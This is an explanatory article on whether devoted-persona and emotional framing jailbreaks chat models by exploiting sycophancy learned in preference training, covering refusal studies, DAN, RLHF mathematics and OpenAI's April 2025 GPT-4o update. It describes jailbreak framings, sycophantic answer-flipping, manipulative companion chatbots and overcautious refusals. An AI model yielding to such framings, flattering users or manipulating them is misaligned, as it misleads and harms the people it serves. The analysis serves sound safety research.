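# Emotional and relational framing as a jailbreak: do devoted personas exploit a model's training to please?

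## Refusals, jailbreaks and the claim about devoted personas

Emotional and relational framing means wording a request to an AI chat model so that a feeling or personal relationship seems to depend on the answer. A prompt may tell the model that it loves the user and fears losing them, or that the user is a member of its family, and then ask for something the model would ordinarily refuse. People have used such prompts since at least 2023 to get around the safety training of commercial chatbots. A common explanation is that developers train chat models to please, and that a loving or needy framing makes this eagerness work against the rest of their training. Evidence supports parts of this explanation, but the explanation combines a claim about what happens with a claim about why it happens, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the other.

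### How a chat model learns to answer and to refuse

A chat model starts out as a language model, a program that predicts the next word or part of a word in a text. In pretraining, developers run it on a very large amount of human writing and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the words that actually came next more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text in almost any voice, such as writing the second half of a quarrel when given the first.

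Developers then turn this text-continuing model into an assistant. Usually they first train it to reproduce sample answers in the style they want, a step called supervised fine-tuning. They then use preference training, in which people or another model pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes a common version, in which developers train a separate preference model to predict those judgements and score any answer, then adjust the chat model until its answers score highly. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It rewards an answer for being judged better, so truth and usefulness count to the extent that the judges recognise and favour them.

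Developers also teach the model what to refuse by collecting requests they do not want it to fulfil, pairing them with answers that decline, and training it on the pairs. The judges in preference training can also mark a refusal as the better answer, so "refusal training" is a convenient name for part of the training process rather than a separate process. The collection of examples is always finite. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) point out in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* that developers must choose which harms, intentions and phrasings to cover, and that other requests inevitably remain unseen. The model has to generalise to those requests, and it can fail to do so when a familiar request is framed in an unfamiliar way.

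This later training also doesn't erase what the model learned in pretraining. A researcher quoted in Science News' *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?* said, "You're just changing the way it expresses things."

The assistant is in a sense a character too. According to Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, OpenAI began opening its system prompt (the standing text a developer places before a conversation) in January 2023 by telling the model that it was ChatGPT, and Anthropic later trained its Claude models on a much fuller personality description. Users can also write a description. A devoted persona is a character that a prompt assigns to the model and whose defining trait is love for the user or dependence on them.

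### Counting refusals

A refusal occurs when a model declines to do something its developers trained it not to do. A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets a model to do what it would refuse if asked plainly. Neither has to involve anything dangerous. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Fortune (2023) that ChatGPT would not predict the winner of the American college basketball tournament for him. He then got a forecast with a jailbreak prompt, which changed only the wording around his request.

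One success like this proves little. A chat model's output is partly random, so the model can refuse a prompt on one try and answer it on the next. Researchers therefore run many trials and report a compliance rate, the share of trials in which the model does what it should have refused to do. Papers that present new attacks call this the attack success rate.

The results depend on how answers are scored. Wang and Zou's group tested models on 296 clearly harmful requests, filtered from a pool of 390 in SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark. They counted an answer as compliance if it gave usable help, even with a warning. Garbled or repetitive answers counted as neither refusal nor compliance but stayed in the total, so the two rates need not add up to 100%. A framing that only made a model's answers garbled would therefore lower its refusal rate without making it more helpful with harmful requests.

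The compliance rate for the plain request matters just as much. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked recent models to try to persuade people on harmful topics such as radicalisation, without using a jailbreak. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied on the extreme topics, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. That test could not have shown whether a loving frame weakens Gemini 3 Pro's refusals, because the model hardly refused even without one. So a study of framing has to report the compliance rates for both the plain and the framed request. It also needs a matched control, which is a comparison prompt that differs from the test prompt only in the feature under test. For example, the control could tell the same story at the same length with a stranger in place of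 a sister.

### Sycophancy

The supposed weakness is called sycophancy, a learned tendency to say or do what pleases the user at the expense of truth or good judgement. In a harmless example from Sharma and colleagues, a user asked GPT-4 which country produced the most rice in 2020, and the model correctly named China. When the user said that this did not sound right, the model apologised and changed its answer to India, though the user had given no evidence. In the same kind of test, Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. Those models are long out of date, but the field based its working understanding of sycophancy on this pattern.

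*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy slightly more narrowly, as a tendency to affirm the user's stated or implied stance even when it conflicts with accuracy or sound judgement. Someone who asks for help with a crime has not necessarily stated any opinion for the model to agree with, so showing that a model agrees too readily does not by itself show that it complies too readily.

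### From appeals to pity to devoted personas

In *Jailbreaking GPT-4V via Self-Adversarial Attacks with System Prompts*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) listed appeals to the model's sympathy among the wordings that can weaken refusals, and attributed their expected effect to pretraining. Romantic prompts had appeared by mid-2024. In *Dan's the man*, Zhang (2024) reported for the BBC on women in China who used prompts to turn ChatGPT into a boyfriend that also ignored some of OpenAI's limits, such as those on explicit language. One student said the boyfriend would "always tell you what you want to hear". These users seem mostly to have wanted company, and the rule-breaking came with the persona.

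In a reporter's informal test, published in Mint, a prompt asking ChatGPT only to be a supportive boyfriend produced tame conversation. The explicit material came when the reporter started again with a prompt for a character exempt from the rules. GPT-4 was harder to jailbreak than the older GPT-3.5, and the attempt on Google's Gemini failed. This is one person's experience, with no fixed set of requests and no control, but it is a reason to be careful about attributing the jailbreak to the romance.

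*Blind Compliance* (Ackles and Whitson, 2026) analyses a persona, written mainly for Claude models, that gives the model a history of being in love with the user and casts refusal as a betrayal of that love. The persona's writer regarded the romance as a foundation of its success. Ackles and Whitson closely read the text through scholarship on coercive control, the pattern of domination in abusive relationships. They did not test the persona against a version without the love story, so whether the love story contributes to the persona's success remains unknown.

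### The argument in three premises

Their paper does set out the reasoning behind the common account. Put as an argument, it goes like this:

1. Preference training gives models a disposition to seek the user's approval.
2. Relational framing makes refusal look like a loss of that approval.
3. In current models this pull can outweigh refusal training.

The conclusion is that relational framing weakens refusals through sycophancy.

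Premise 1 supports the argument only if training taught the model to please whoever is talking to it. But the approval that counts during training comes from a judge, who is usually not the person who later chats with the model. Ackles and Whitson first describe RLHF as orienting models towards the evaluator's approval, then speak of a model trained to seek the user's. The two can conflict. A judge who marks down help with a crime is rewarding refusal, so a model that had learned only to satisfy such judges would have a reason to keep refusing when a user pressed for that help.

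There is some evidence that preference training rewards agreement with a user's opinions. Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's views was among the better predictors of which answer human judges preferred. But *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that the pressure towards agreement varies with the subject, how the judges worked and whether the user's claim was valid. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreeing was appropriate. It is also unsettled whether sycophancy begins with preference training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work that found sycophancy in models that had only been pretrained, and a later attempt that failed to find it in OpenAI's pretrained models.

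Premise 2 concerns what the wording of a prompt does, and friendly wording can evidently make a model much more likely to agree with the user. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports that a model agreed with the user's stance on contested topics 93% of the time when the prompt set up a casual chat between friends, 5% with no persona, and 2% when the model was cast as an expert giving an honest assessment. The test was about opinions, though, and a model that agrees with a friend's view may still refuse to help the friend do harm. The premise also asserts that the friendly framing works by putting approval at stake, which the figures don't show.

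Premise 3 compares the strength of two influences and includes the word "current", so it will go out of date sooner than the other premises. A persona that worked on last year's model shows little about this year's. Ackles and Whitson studied the version of the persona that its writer recommended for Claude Opus models before Opus 5.5, and they note that the writer's prompts for Opus 5.5 use an entirely different device. That might mean that devotion had stopped working, or only that the writer had found something easier.

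### What happens and why it happens

The argument's conclusion contains two claims. The effect claim is that relational framing reduces refusals, whatever the reason. The explanation claim is that it does so by exploiting sycophancy learned in preference training. The explanation claim can be true only if the effect claim is true, but the effect could have a different cause.

An example with invented numbers, based on Riedl's basketball question, shows how the effect claim can be true while the explanation claim is false. Suppose that a chatbot declines to make a forecast in 90 of 100 plain trials, but in only 50 when the prompt says that the user is the model's sister. A matched control that replaces the sister with a stranger leaves refusals at 90, so the effect claim is true for this model and this request. Now suppose that developers take the same pretrained model and teach it to refuse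 from written examples alone, with no preference judgements at any point, and the sister prompt still reduces refusals from 90 to 50. Nobody rewarded this version for winning a judge's approval, so the prompt cannot be exploiting sycophancy learned that way. A more likely reason is that both versions learned from stories and letters in which people tend to do favours for their sisters. The explanation claim would then be false, even though the drop in refusals would be just as large.

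Much of the evidence cited for the common account concerns only whether framing works, not why. Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* reports that research at the Wharton business school suggests models may be vulnerable to many of the persuasion tactics that influence people. If so, that is a reason to take framing seriously, but the finding would hold equally for a model that imitates human writing and for one that craves approval.

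Testing the explanation requires changing how sycophantic a model is and measuring whether its refusals change. Wang and colleagues did this with three Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and found a weaker link between sycophancy and refusals than the common account would predict. They trained each model on sycophantic answers, then compared it with a version trained on the same answers by a method meant to limit how much sycophancy the model picked up. In the largest model, the method cut sycophancy by 53.5 percentage points, but refusals of plain harmful requests rose by only 1.7. In the smallest, sycophancy fell by 43 points and refusals also fell, by about 7. The results fit the explanation better when the harmful requests included praise, trust, dependence or disappointment. For these requests, training on sycophantic answers lowered refusals by between 8 and 28 points, and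 the corrective method recovered much of the loss or more than all of it. These requests roughly match the setting the argument is about, although the added wording also explicitly urged the model to comply. Wang and colleagues still describe it as a hypothesis that a model knows a request is harmful and answers anyway to please, because they did not separately measure whether the models recognised the harm.

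## Five kinds of emotional and relational framing

Emotional and relational framing covers several kinds of pressure, which may work in different ways. For example, a model could resist flattery but give way when a user tells it to play a frightened lover, or the reverse. The kinds differ partly in who feels what in the situation the prompt sets up, and partly in what a refusal would mean in that situation.

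*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families by how they work, partly to help software detect them. It puts emotion, praise and reminders of past cooperation in one category under persuasion, and role-play in a different family. That may be enough for detection, but it groups a distressed stranger with a flatterer and splits a devoted persona between two families. The explanation claim needs finer divisions because only some of these framings offer the model approval.

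Mark Riedl's basketball question, which ChatGPT refused when he asked it plainly, can serve as a harmless example of all five kinds.

| Framing | Who feels what | What refusing would mean | The basketball question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own emotion | The user is sad, afraid or in trouble | Leaving someone in distress | The user has had a miserable week and writes that a prediction would cheer them up |
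| Praise or a claimed bond | The user admires or trusts the model, which ought to be grateful or loyal | Ingratitude, or letting a friend down | The user calls the model an old friend and the best analyst they know |
| A relationship between characters in a scene | One character loves or depends on another | Making a character behave coldly, or spoiling the story | In a short story, a granddaughter asks her grandfather for his prediction |
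| A devoted persona | The character assigned to the model loves the user and fears losing them | Betraying or losing the beloved | The model plays a partner who adores the user, and the user asks for a prediction |
| A relationship built up over a long conversation | The user and the model seem to have grown close | Sudden coldness towards a companion | After weeks of friendly talk about family and sport, the user asks for a prediction |

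A user can appeal to their own emotions, such as distress, without any relationship with the model. The appeal may also be sincere.

Praise and claimed bonds are about the model itself. A user who claims to be the model's sister belongs in this category, because the user isn't asking the model to play anyone. This framing fits the common account most directly, because the user offers approval and can take it away.

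In a scene between characters, the affection is between people in a story and need not involve the user's opinion of the model. The characters' relationship can still affect whether the model refuses. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) reports that relabelling the victim in a violent request as an intimate partner, with nothing else changed, multiplied non-refusals by 4.4 in ChatGPT 5.2 and by 10.8 in Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of those requests expressed affection for the model, so a tendency to seek approval doesn't readily explain the increase.

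With a devoted persona, the model plays a character who loves the actual user throughout the conversation. This is harder to tell apart from a scene when users write themselves into the story. A rough test is who wants the answer. It is a scene if a granddaughter in the story wants her grandfather's prediction, and a devoted persona if the user wants it and has cast the model as an adoring partner.

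A framing counts as a relationship built up over a long conversation only if the relationship actually developed in that conversation. If a prompt merely states that the model has loved the user for two years, the history is invented and the framing is still a devoted persona. Multi-turn tests don't necessarily cover this kind of framing. Giarrusso's group collected 1,364 conversations in which 48 students tried to get past the restrictions of one small model, but the conversations averaged only about three adversarial prompts each, which is enough for insistence or flattery but hardly enough to develop intimacy.

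### Attachment styles and limerence

Ackles and Whitson studied a persona in limerence with the user, and other descriptions of needy or devoted characters draw on the psychology of attachment. Limerence and attachment are concepts about people, so applying them to a text model requires careful definition.

Attachment theory began with John Bowlby, a British psychoanalyst. According to the University of Illinois' *Adult Attachment Theory and Research*, later researchers assumed that the same motivational system produces the bonds between parents and children and between adult partners. In 1987 two of them, Hazan and Shaver, wrote three short descriptions of how people feel and behave in romantic relationships, and asked adults to choose the one that fitted them best. Baylor University's *17.2 Attachment in Adulthood* calls these styles secure, avoidant and anxious/ambivalent. A secure person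 is comfortable with closeness and with depending on a partner. An anxious person worries that their partner doesn't really love them or will leave. An avoidant person finds closeness uncomfortable and keeps a distance.

Many psychologists now score anxiety and avoidance separately, so that a person can be high on both. Someone low on both counts as secure.

Limerence is a more extreme state, which the psychologist Dorothy Tennov defined in 1979 as an obsessive desire to have one's feelings returned by a particular person, whom she called the limerent object. According to *Development and Validation of the Limerence Questionnaire (LQ-11)* (Marshall, Waldeck and colleagues, 2025), an intense fear of rejection seems to underlie limerence, and uncertainty about the other person's feelings strengthens it. People in this state feel elated at any sign of affection and despair at any sign of disapproval.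 When the researchers analysed answers from people who had experienced limerence, the questions fell into two groups, which they named "Intense Need for Attachment" and "Neglect to Self and Others".

A prompt writer would choose limerence over ordinary love because the supposed mechanism needs a love that one refusal might end. *An Overview of Attachment Theory and Research* (Mikulincer and Shaver, 2023) describes secure people as staying fairly calm under stress because they can rely on supportive partners. A character like that could turn down a request and expect the relationship to survive. Even with a limerent character, though, psychology doesn't straightforwardly predict obedience. Marshall and colleagues note that people in limerence often avoid the person they long for, because they fear rejection and don't want to damage the fantasy.

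### Giving an attachment style to a model

Researchers have assigned attachment styles to language models for harmless purposes. In *Machine Love* (2023), a model asked to answer a questionnaire as a person with a given style gave answers typical of such people. *Chatting Up Attachment* (2024) describes simulated interviews with characters played by a language model, each given a short description of its style. Their answers clustered clearly by style.

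Zhou, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?*, gave 32 models a standard 36-item questionnaire, scored from 1 to 7, and then tried to change some models' scores by prompting. The old GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 4.7 for anxiety without an assigned style, 6.9 when prompted for an anxious style, and 1.8 when prompted for an avoidant one. It makes more sense to read the score as a description of the character the model is currently producing than as a measure of a lasting attachment inside the model, because a change of prompt would probably not move such a measure across most of the scale.

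The prompts changed conversations as well as questionnaire answers. In test conversations with friends and romantic partners, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 4.21 out of 5 for engagement without an assigned style and 2.07 with the avoidant style. Zhou and colleagues use "attachment style" to describe observable patterns, such as offering comfort without being asked or repeatedly seeking reassurance. In this sense, a persona is anxious if its text shows worry about being left, which doesn't imply that the model itself feels anxious.

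These conversations were about comfort, shared tasks, disagreements and social advice, so they don't show whether an anxious persona refuses less. But they do suggest a useful matched control. A researcher could make the same request of a model under two personas of equal length and detail, one anxiously devoted to the user and one fond but secure. If refusals fell equally under both, fear of losing the user would not explain the drop.

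### The coercive-control argument

Ackles and Whitson think the relationship matters and that most research on persona jailbreaks has overlooked it. They argue that researchers tend to treat the assigned identity as a means to an end and to judge a jailbreak by its output. Ackles and Whitson instead study the interaction between the user and the model.

They first argue that a model can take part in a relationship, whether or not it has any experiences. They cite a 1994 finding by Clifford Nass and colleagues that people apply social norms such as politeness to computers, even while knowing that computers have no self or human motives. For the model's side, they adopt the view of Murray Shanahan and colleagues that a language model plays roles and has no true self underneath them. They can therefore discuss a model playing a frightened lover without claiming that the model is frightened.

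The first premise of the common account is that preference training makes models seek approval. Ackles and Whitson extend this premise to newer methods in which another model does much of the judging, arguing that these methods still rely on human ratings collected earlier.

Ackles and Whitson's last step is to apply the concept of coercive control, which they take from Evan Stark. His book, which influenced legislation in England and Wales, treats coercive control as a pattern, not a series of separate acts. They see the same pattern in a conversation where the user sets the pace and terms, gives the model an identity, and makes affection depend on compliance. They conclude that such prompts "exploit the training's success". If so, a model more attuned to the user's needs would be no safer, because such prompts use that attunement.

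This is a close reading of one document and contains no experiment. Ackles and Whitson say that not all of its conclusions apply to other jailbreaks. A close reading can show how a prompt portrays refusal and suggest why the prompt works, but only an experiment could test that explanation.

Some steps also have more support than others. Nass and colleagues studied how people treat computers, so their work bears on the user's side of the relationship, not the model's. Shanahan's role-play view fits the rival explanation, that the model imitates human writing, at least as well as it fits the idea that training makes the model seek approval.

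A further difficulty is that one of Ackles and Whitson's own examples worked without romance. DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", was an early jailbreak persona with no rules. They report success rates of at least 95% for it on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when it first appeared, and attribute this to a conflict between the models' safety training and their tendency to follow instructions. A devoted persona is also a set of instructions, so the same conflict might explain its effect, with the romance adding little. However, the writer of the devoted persona claims that DAN-like prompts did not work on Claude. If that is right, something about the newer persona made a difference, but not necessarily the romance, since the persona contains much else.

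### Authority, ordinary role-play and companion apps

An appeal to authority depends on rank or expertise. If a user claimed to be a tournament official entitled to a prediction, refusing would be disobedient, but it wouldn't hurt anyone's feelings. Giarrusso and colleagues separate authority from emotion and praise, and they put claims to special access, such as an administrator's, in another family. A parent has both authority and affection, so a prompt in which a mother orders her child to answer would need two controls, perhaps an employer who gives the same order and a mother who only asks.

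Role-play without a relationship is harder to separate from devotion, because a devoted persona always includes role-play. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) describes classic psychology experiments rerun with language models as the participants. In one that asked participants to divide rewards between groups, models often refused to take part, and each of the two tested personas sharply reduced refusals compared with no persona. Whether any assigned role would have done the same remains untested, and finding out would require a persona with no personality, such as a bare name. Without that comparison, a drop in refusals between no persona and a devoted one can't be attributed to devotion, since having a persona at all might account for some or all of it.

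Companion apps show the reverse, with a devoted character putting pressure on the person. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o hold short conversations with characters on six popular apps, then sent a goodbye and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times for each app. On five of the apps, the researchers judged an average of 37.4% of the replies manipulative, with a high of 59% on one app. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. About a fifth of the manipulative replies implied that the character would be hurt if the user left.

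In a follow-up experiment, 1,161 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. They sent an average of 0.23 more messages when the chatbot replied with a neutral farewell, 0.93 when it pleaded that it needed them, and 3.60 when it hinted that it had one more thing to say. The plea had the smallest effect of the five tactics tested, and about a fifth of the people who replied to it pushed back. Guilt did not explain why people stayed.

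A needy companion app and a devoted jailbreak persona may both claim to live only for the user. But the app puts pressure on a person, and the company may profit when that person stays. In the jailbreak, the user writes the neediness, and any effect it has is on the model. De Freitas and colleagues' results are about people, so they don't help show that a model yields to the same words.

### Two hard cases

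Suppose a user has taken a second dose of a medicine by mistake, is frightened, and asks whether this is dangerous. An overcautious model might refuse a plain question about double doses but answer this one, which appeals to the user's own emotion. Taken literally, the definition of a jailbreak would wrongly cover this message. The definition should apply only if the plain refusal was correct and the framing gave no good reason to change it. Here the user expresses fear but also reports a fact that makes an answer more appropriate. A matched control would have to keep the mistaken dose and remove only the fear.

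The same user might instead ask for something that the model really should refuse. Refusing would then really mean leaving someone in distress. In interviews reported in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), people who had sought mental health support from chatbots described refusals as a sudden withdrawal of support, and they often judged from a refusal whether they had done something wrong. Gentler wording didn't reliably solve this, and one person preferred blunt refusals because they were easy to recognise.

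A model can, however, refuse the request and still support the person. *PsychoSafe* (2026) describes refusals that begin with a clear but supportive no, offer a brief calming or self-help step, point to outside help and close with a few supportive words. Anyone scoring such an answer should count it as a refusal, however warm it is, because counting it as compliance would overstate how often emotional appeals work.

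In the other case, the user has no plan. A user and a companion character have been acting out a shared life for weeks. One evening the imaginary couple watch basketball, the user asks who will win the tournament, and the character makes a prediction the model would ordinarily refuse to give. This kind of companionship is common. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* reports that De Freitas found in an earlier study that about half of the users of Replika, a companion app, had a romantic relationship with their AI companion.

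Giarrusso and colleagues describe jailbreaks in which an attacker leads a model to a forbidden answer through a series of innocent-looking steps. A transcript of the basketball evening could look much the same, although this user had no such aim. The five kinds of framing describe wording and circumstances, so a reader can apply them without knowing the user's intentions. The conversation also counts as a jailbreak, because the definition concerns what the model does. It would still be unfair to call the user an attacker, and a developer might reasonably treat the two differently.

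It is less clear which kind of framing this is. If the character was affectionate from the start, the conversation began with a devoted persona, and the weeks of shared history added to its effect. Asking the same character the same question in a new conversation would help separate the effect of the persona from that of the history. The conversation's length is another possible cause, since a model may move away from its trained assistant character during a long conversation on any subject (persona drift). To test whether closeness matters, a researcher would also need to ask the basketball question after an equally long conversation with the same character about something impersonal, such as repairing a bicycle.

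## How preference training rewards pleasing the user

The first premise of the common account is that preference training disposes a model to seek the user's approval. Mathematically, even a slight preference among judges for agreeable answers can greatly change the model's behaviour. Whether judges have that preference depends on who they are and what they are comparing.

### From comparisons to rewards

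Suppose that a judge compares two answers, y and z, to a prompt, x. The choice shows which answer won but not by how much, so the developer needs a way to turn many wins and losses into scores. The usual way is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a score, and that its chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(y beats z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x, z))))

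P(y beats z) is the probability that a judge prefers y to z. The score r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and exp means e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is 0.5 higher wins 62% of the time, and one whose reward is 2 higher wins 88% of the time. Adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing, so a reward is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other answers to the same prompt.

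The preference model, also called a reward model, learns to output these scores. Training adjusts it until the formula makes the judges' recorded choices as probable as possible. If judges picked the agreeing answer in 62% of otherwise similar pairs, agreeing answers would score about 0.5 higher. This difference would be the same whether the judges shared the user's mistake or liked a warmer tone.

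### From rewards to behaviour

Next, the developer adjusts the chat model so that its answers earn higher rewards. A reward model only approximates good judgement, so if the developer pushed without limit, the chat model could drift into odd text that happens to score well. The objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting model and π is the new one. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of new probability to old, and it is zero only when the two models are identical. The number β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence, so a small β allows large changes.

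If the new model could take on any probabilities at all, the best solution would be:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). Dividing by Z(x) makes the new probabilities of all answers to x add up to one. If we call this solution π* and write the reward in terms of π* and π₀, the objective for prompt x becomes β log Z(x) − β × KL(π, π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so no other π does better.

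The following numbers are illustrative. A user wrongly insists that India produced the most rice in 2020. The starting model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time, so the odds of agreement are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Every agreeing answer earns 0.5 more reward than every correction, and β is 0.25. Training therefore multiplies the odds by exp(0.5/0.25), or about 7.4, which raises them to about 3.2. The model now agrees about 76% of the time, although the judges preferred agreement by only 62 to 38.

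The result depends heavily on the inputs. With a β of 1, agreement would rise only to 41%. If the starting model had agreed 1% of the time, the original β would raise it to about 7%. If corrections had earned the extra 0.5, agreement would have fallen from 30% to about 5%. The formula makes whichever behaviour earns more reward more common, and real training algorithms only approximate it.

### What judges have rewarded

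In 2023 Sharma and colleagues looked for a reward gap of this kind in the data behind early chat models. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset in which Anthropic's crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful answer. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and the researchers fitted a statistical model to predict the crowdworkers' choices from these labels. The model predicted 71.3% of unseen choices correctly, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

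Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer won, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 56% chance of winning corresponds to a reward lead of about 0.24, roughly half the lead in the rice example. With the same β of 0.25, even this smaller lead would raise agreement from 30% to about 53%.

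Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions and compared persuasive answers that agreed with the user against answers that corrected the user. The preference model rated the agreeing answer higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually rated a correction with an explanation higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it favored the agreeing answer 45% of the time. Human crowdworkers also mostly chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

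Those crowdworkers were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs, and they could not look anything up. Nobody was flattering them, so when they chose the agreeing answer, they probably found it convincing. A model trained on such choices learns to give answers that sound right to people who can't check them. This can lead it to agree with users without any tendency to seek their approval.

Optimising against the Claude 2 preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When the researchers sampled up to 32 answers and kept the highest-scoring one, the model repeated users' mistakes less often and was less swayed by the answers users suggested. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to tailor its feedback to what they liked. It was already somewhat sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier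 training must have contributed.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta compared three sets of human judgements. They had a language model rate how far each answer validated the user's claim, then counted how often people preferred the more validating answer and subtracted how often they preferred the less validating one. They also separated claims that deserved agreement from those that did not.

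| Dataset | Who judged | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset | Crowdworkers, choosing as if they had written the request | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public on an open website | +8.6 points | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | +4.1 | −2.3 |

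In all three datasets, the most common result was a tie. In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, judges favoured validation more when the claim was valid than when it was a mistaken moral or interpersonal one, which is roughly what a developer would want. Chatbot Arena showed the opposite pattern. These results only weakly support the idea that people generally reward flattery, but a model might still learn to associate agreement with reward in general from data in which most agreement was deserved. The Meta researchers did not train models on these datasets, so they could not tell whether that happens.

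### When training amplifies agreement

In the rice example every agreeing answer earned the same reward, but real rewards vary from answer to answer. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia work out what happens then. Suppose that the user is wrong. For each answer that the starting model might give, compute exp(reward/β), then take the average over the agreeing answers and, separately, over the correcting ones, weighting each answer by how likely the starting model is to give it. Training makes agreement more common exactly when the agreeing answers have the higher average. (The paper's own β is the inverse of the one used here.)

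With a large β, which keeps the new model close to the old one, this reduces to comparing the two groups' average rewards. With a small β, rare answers with very high rewards can decide the outcome. Suppose every agreeing answer gets a reward of 1, while corrections get 0 nine times out of ten and 5 the tenth time. Agreement has the higher average reward, 1 against 0.5, and with a β of 10 training makes it slightly more common. With a β of 1, the few high-reward corrections have more influence than all the other answers, and agreement becomes rarer. A developer therefore can't always tell from average rewards whether training will make agreement more or less common.

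The gap comes from comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. Shapira and colleagues suggest that judges might favour agreement because they find it more supportive, even if they don't share the user's belief, or because they hold the same mistaken belief. Shared mistakes would be most common when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, so they conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic models than independent judging does. Chatbot Arena works this way, and its judges showed by far the strongest preference for agreement with invalid moral claims. That fits the conjecture but doesn't test it, because the datasets also differ in their questions and answers.

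Shapira and colleagues tested how common such gaps are, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under an instruction to agree with the user and 64 under an instruction to correct the user. They then scored the answers with three openly available reward models, which ranged from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The correcting answers had the higher average reward on most prompts, but the agreeing answers did on roughly 30–40%.

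The gap predicted how a chat model's behaviour changed when the researchers sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest reward. Sycophancy rose with the number of samples on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and fell on the others. A model trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than it had been before that training. The researchers acknowledge a weakness in the 30–40% figure. The two instructions may have produced different writing styles as well as different opinions, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. The reward models are also much smaller than many of those behind commercial chatbots.

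Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a mistaken user. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement. It is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the two averages, or zero if the agreeing answers do not have the higher average. In the rice example, the penalty is 0.25 × 2, or 0.5, which cancels the reward gap and leaves agreement at its original 30%. The penalty would not reduce the sycophancy the model already had before preference training.

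It also needs software that reliably detects agreement and a way to tell whether the user is wrong. Telling whether the user is wrong is much easier when the subject is rice production than when it is a quarrel with a friend. Shapira and colleagues proved that the correction is the smallest possible but did not train a model with it. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement score when selecting among sampled answers.

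### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A 2025 OpenAI update showed the problem in ChatGPT, which by the company's count had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o on 25 April. The new version flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, so OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

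OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI said user ratings can favour more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. ChatGPT's memory of users also made the problem worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

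The checks before release did not stop the update. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release tests specifically measured sycophancy. The company went ahead because of the positive response from users, so user approval influenced both the update's training and the decision to release it.

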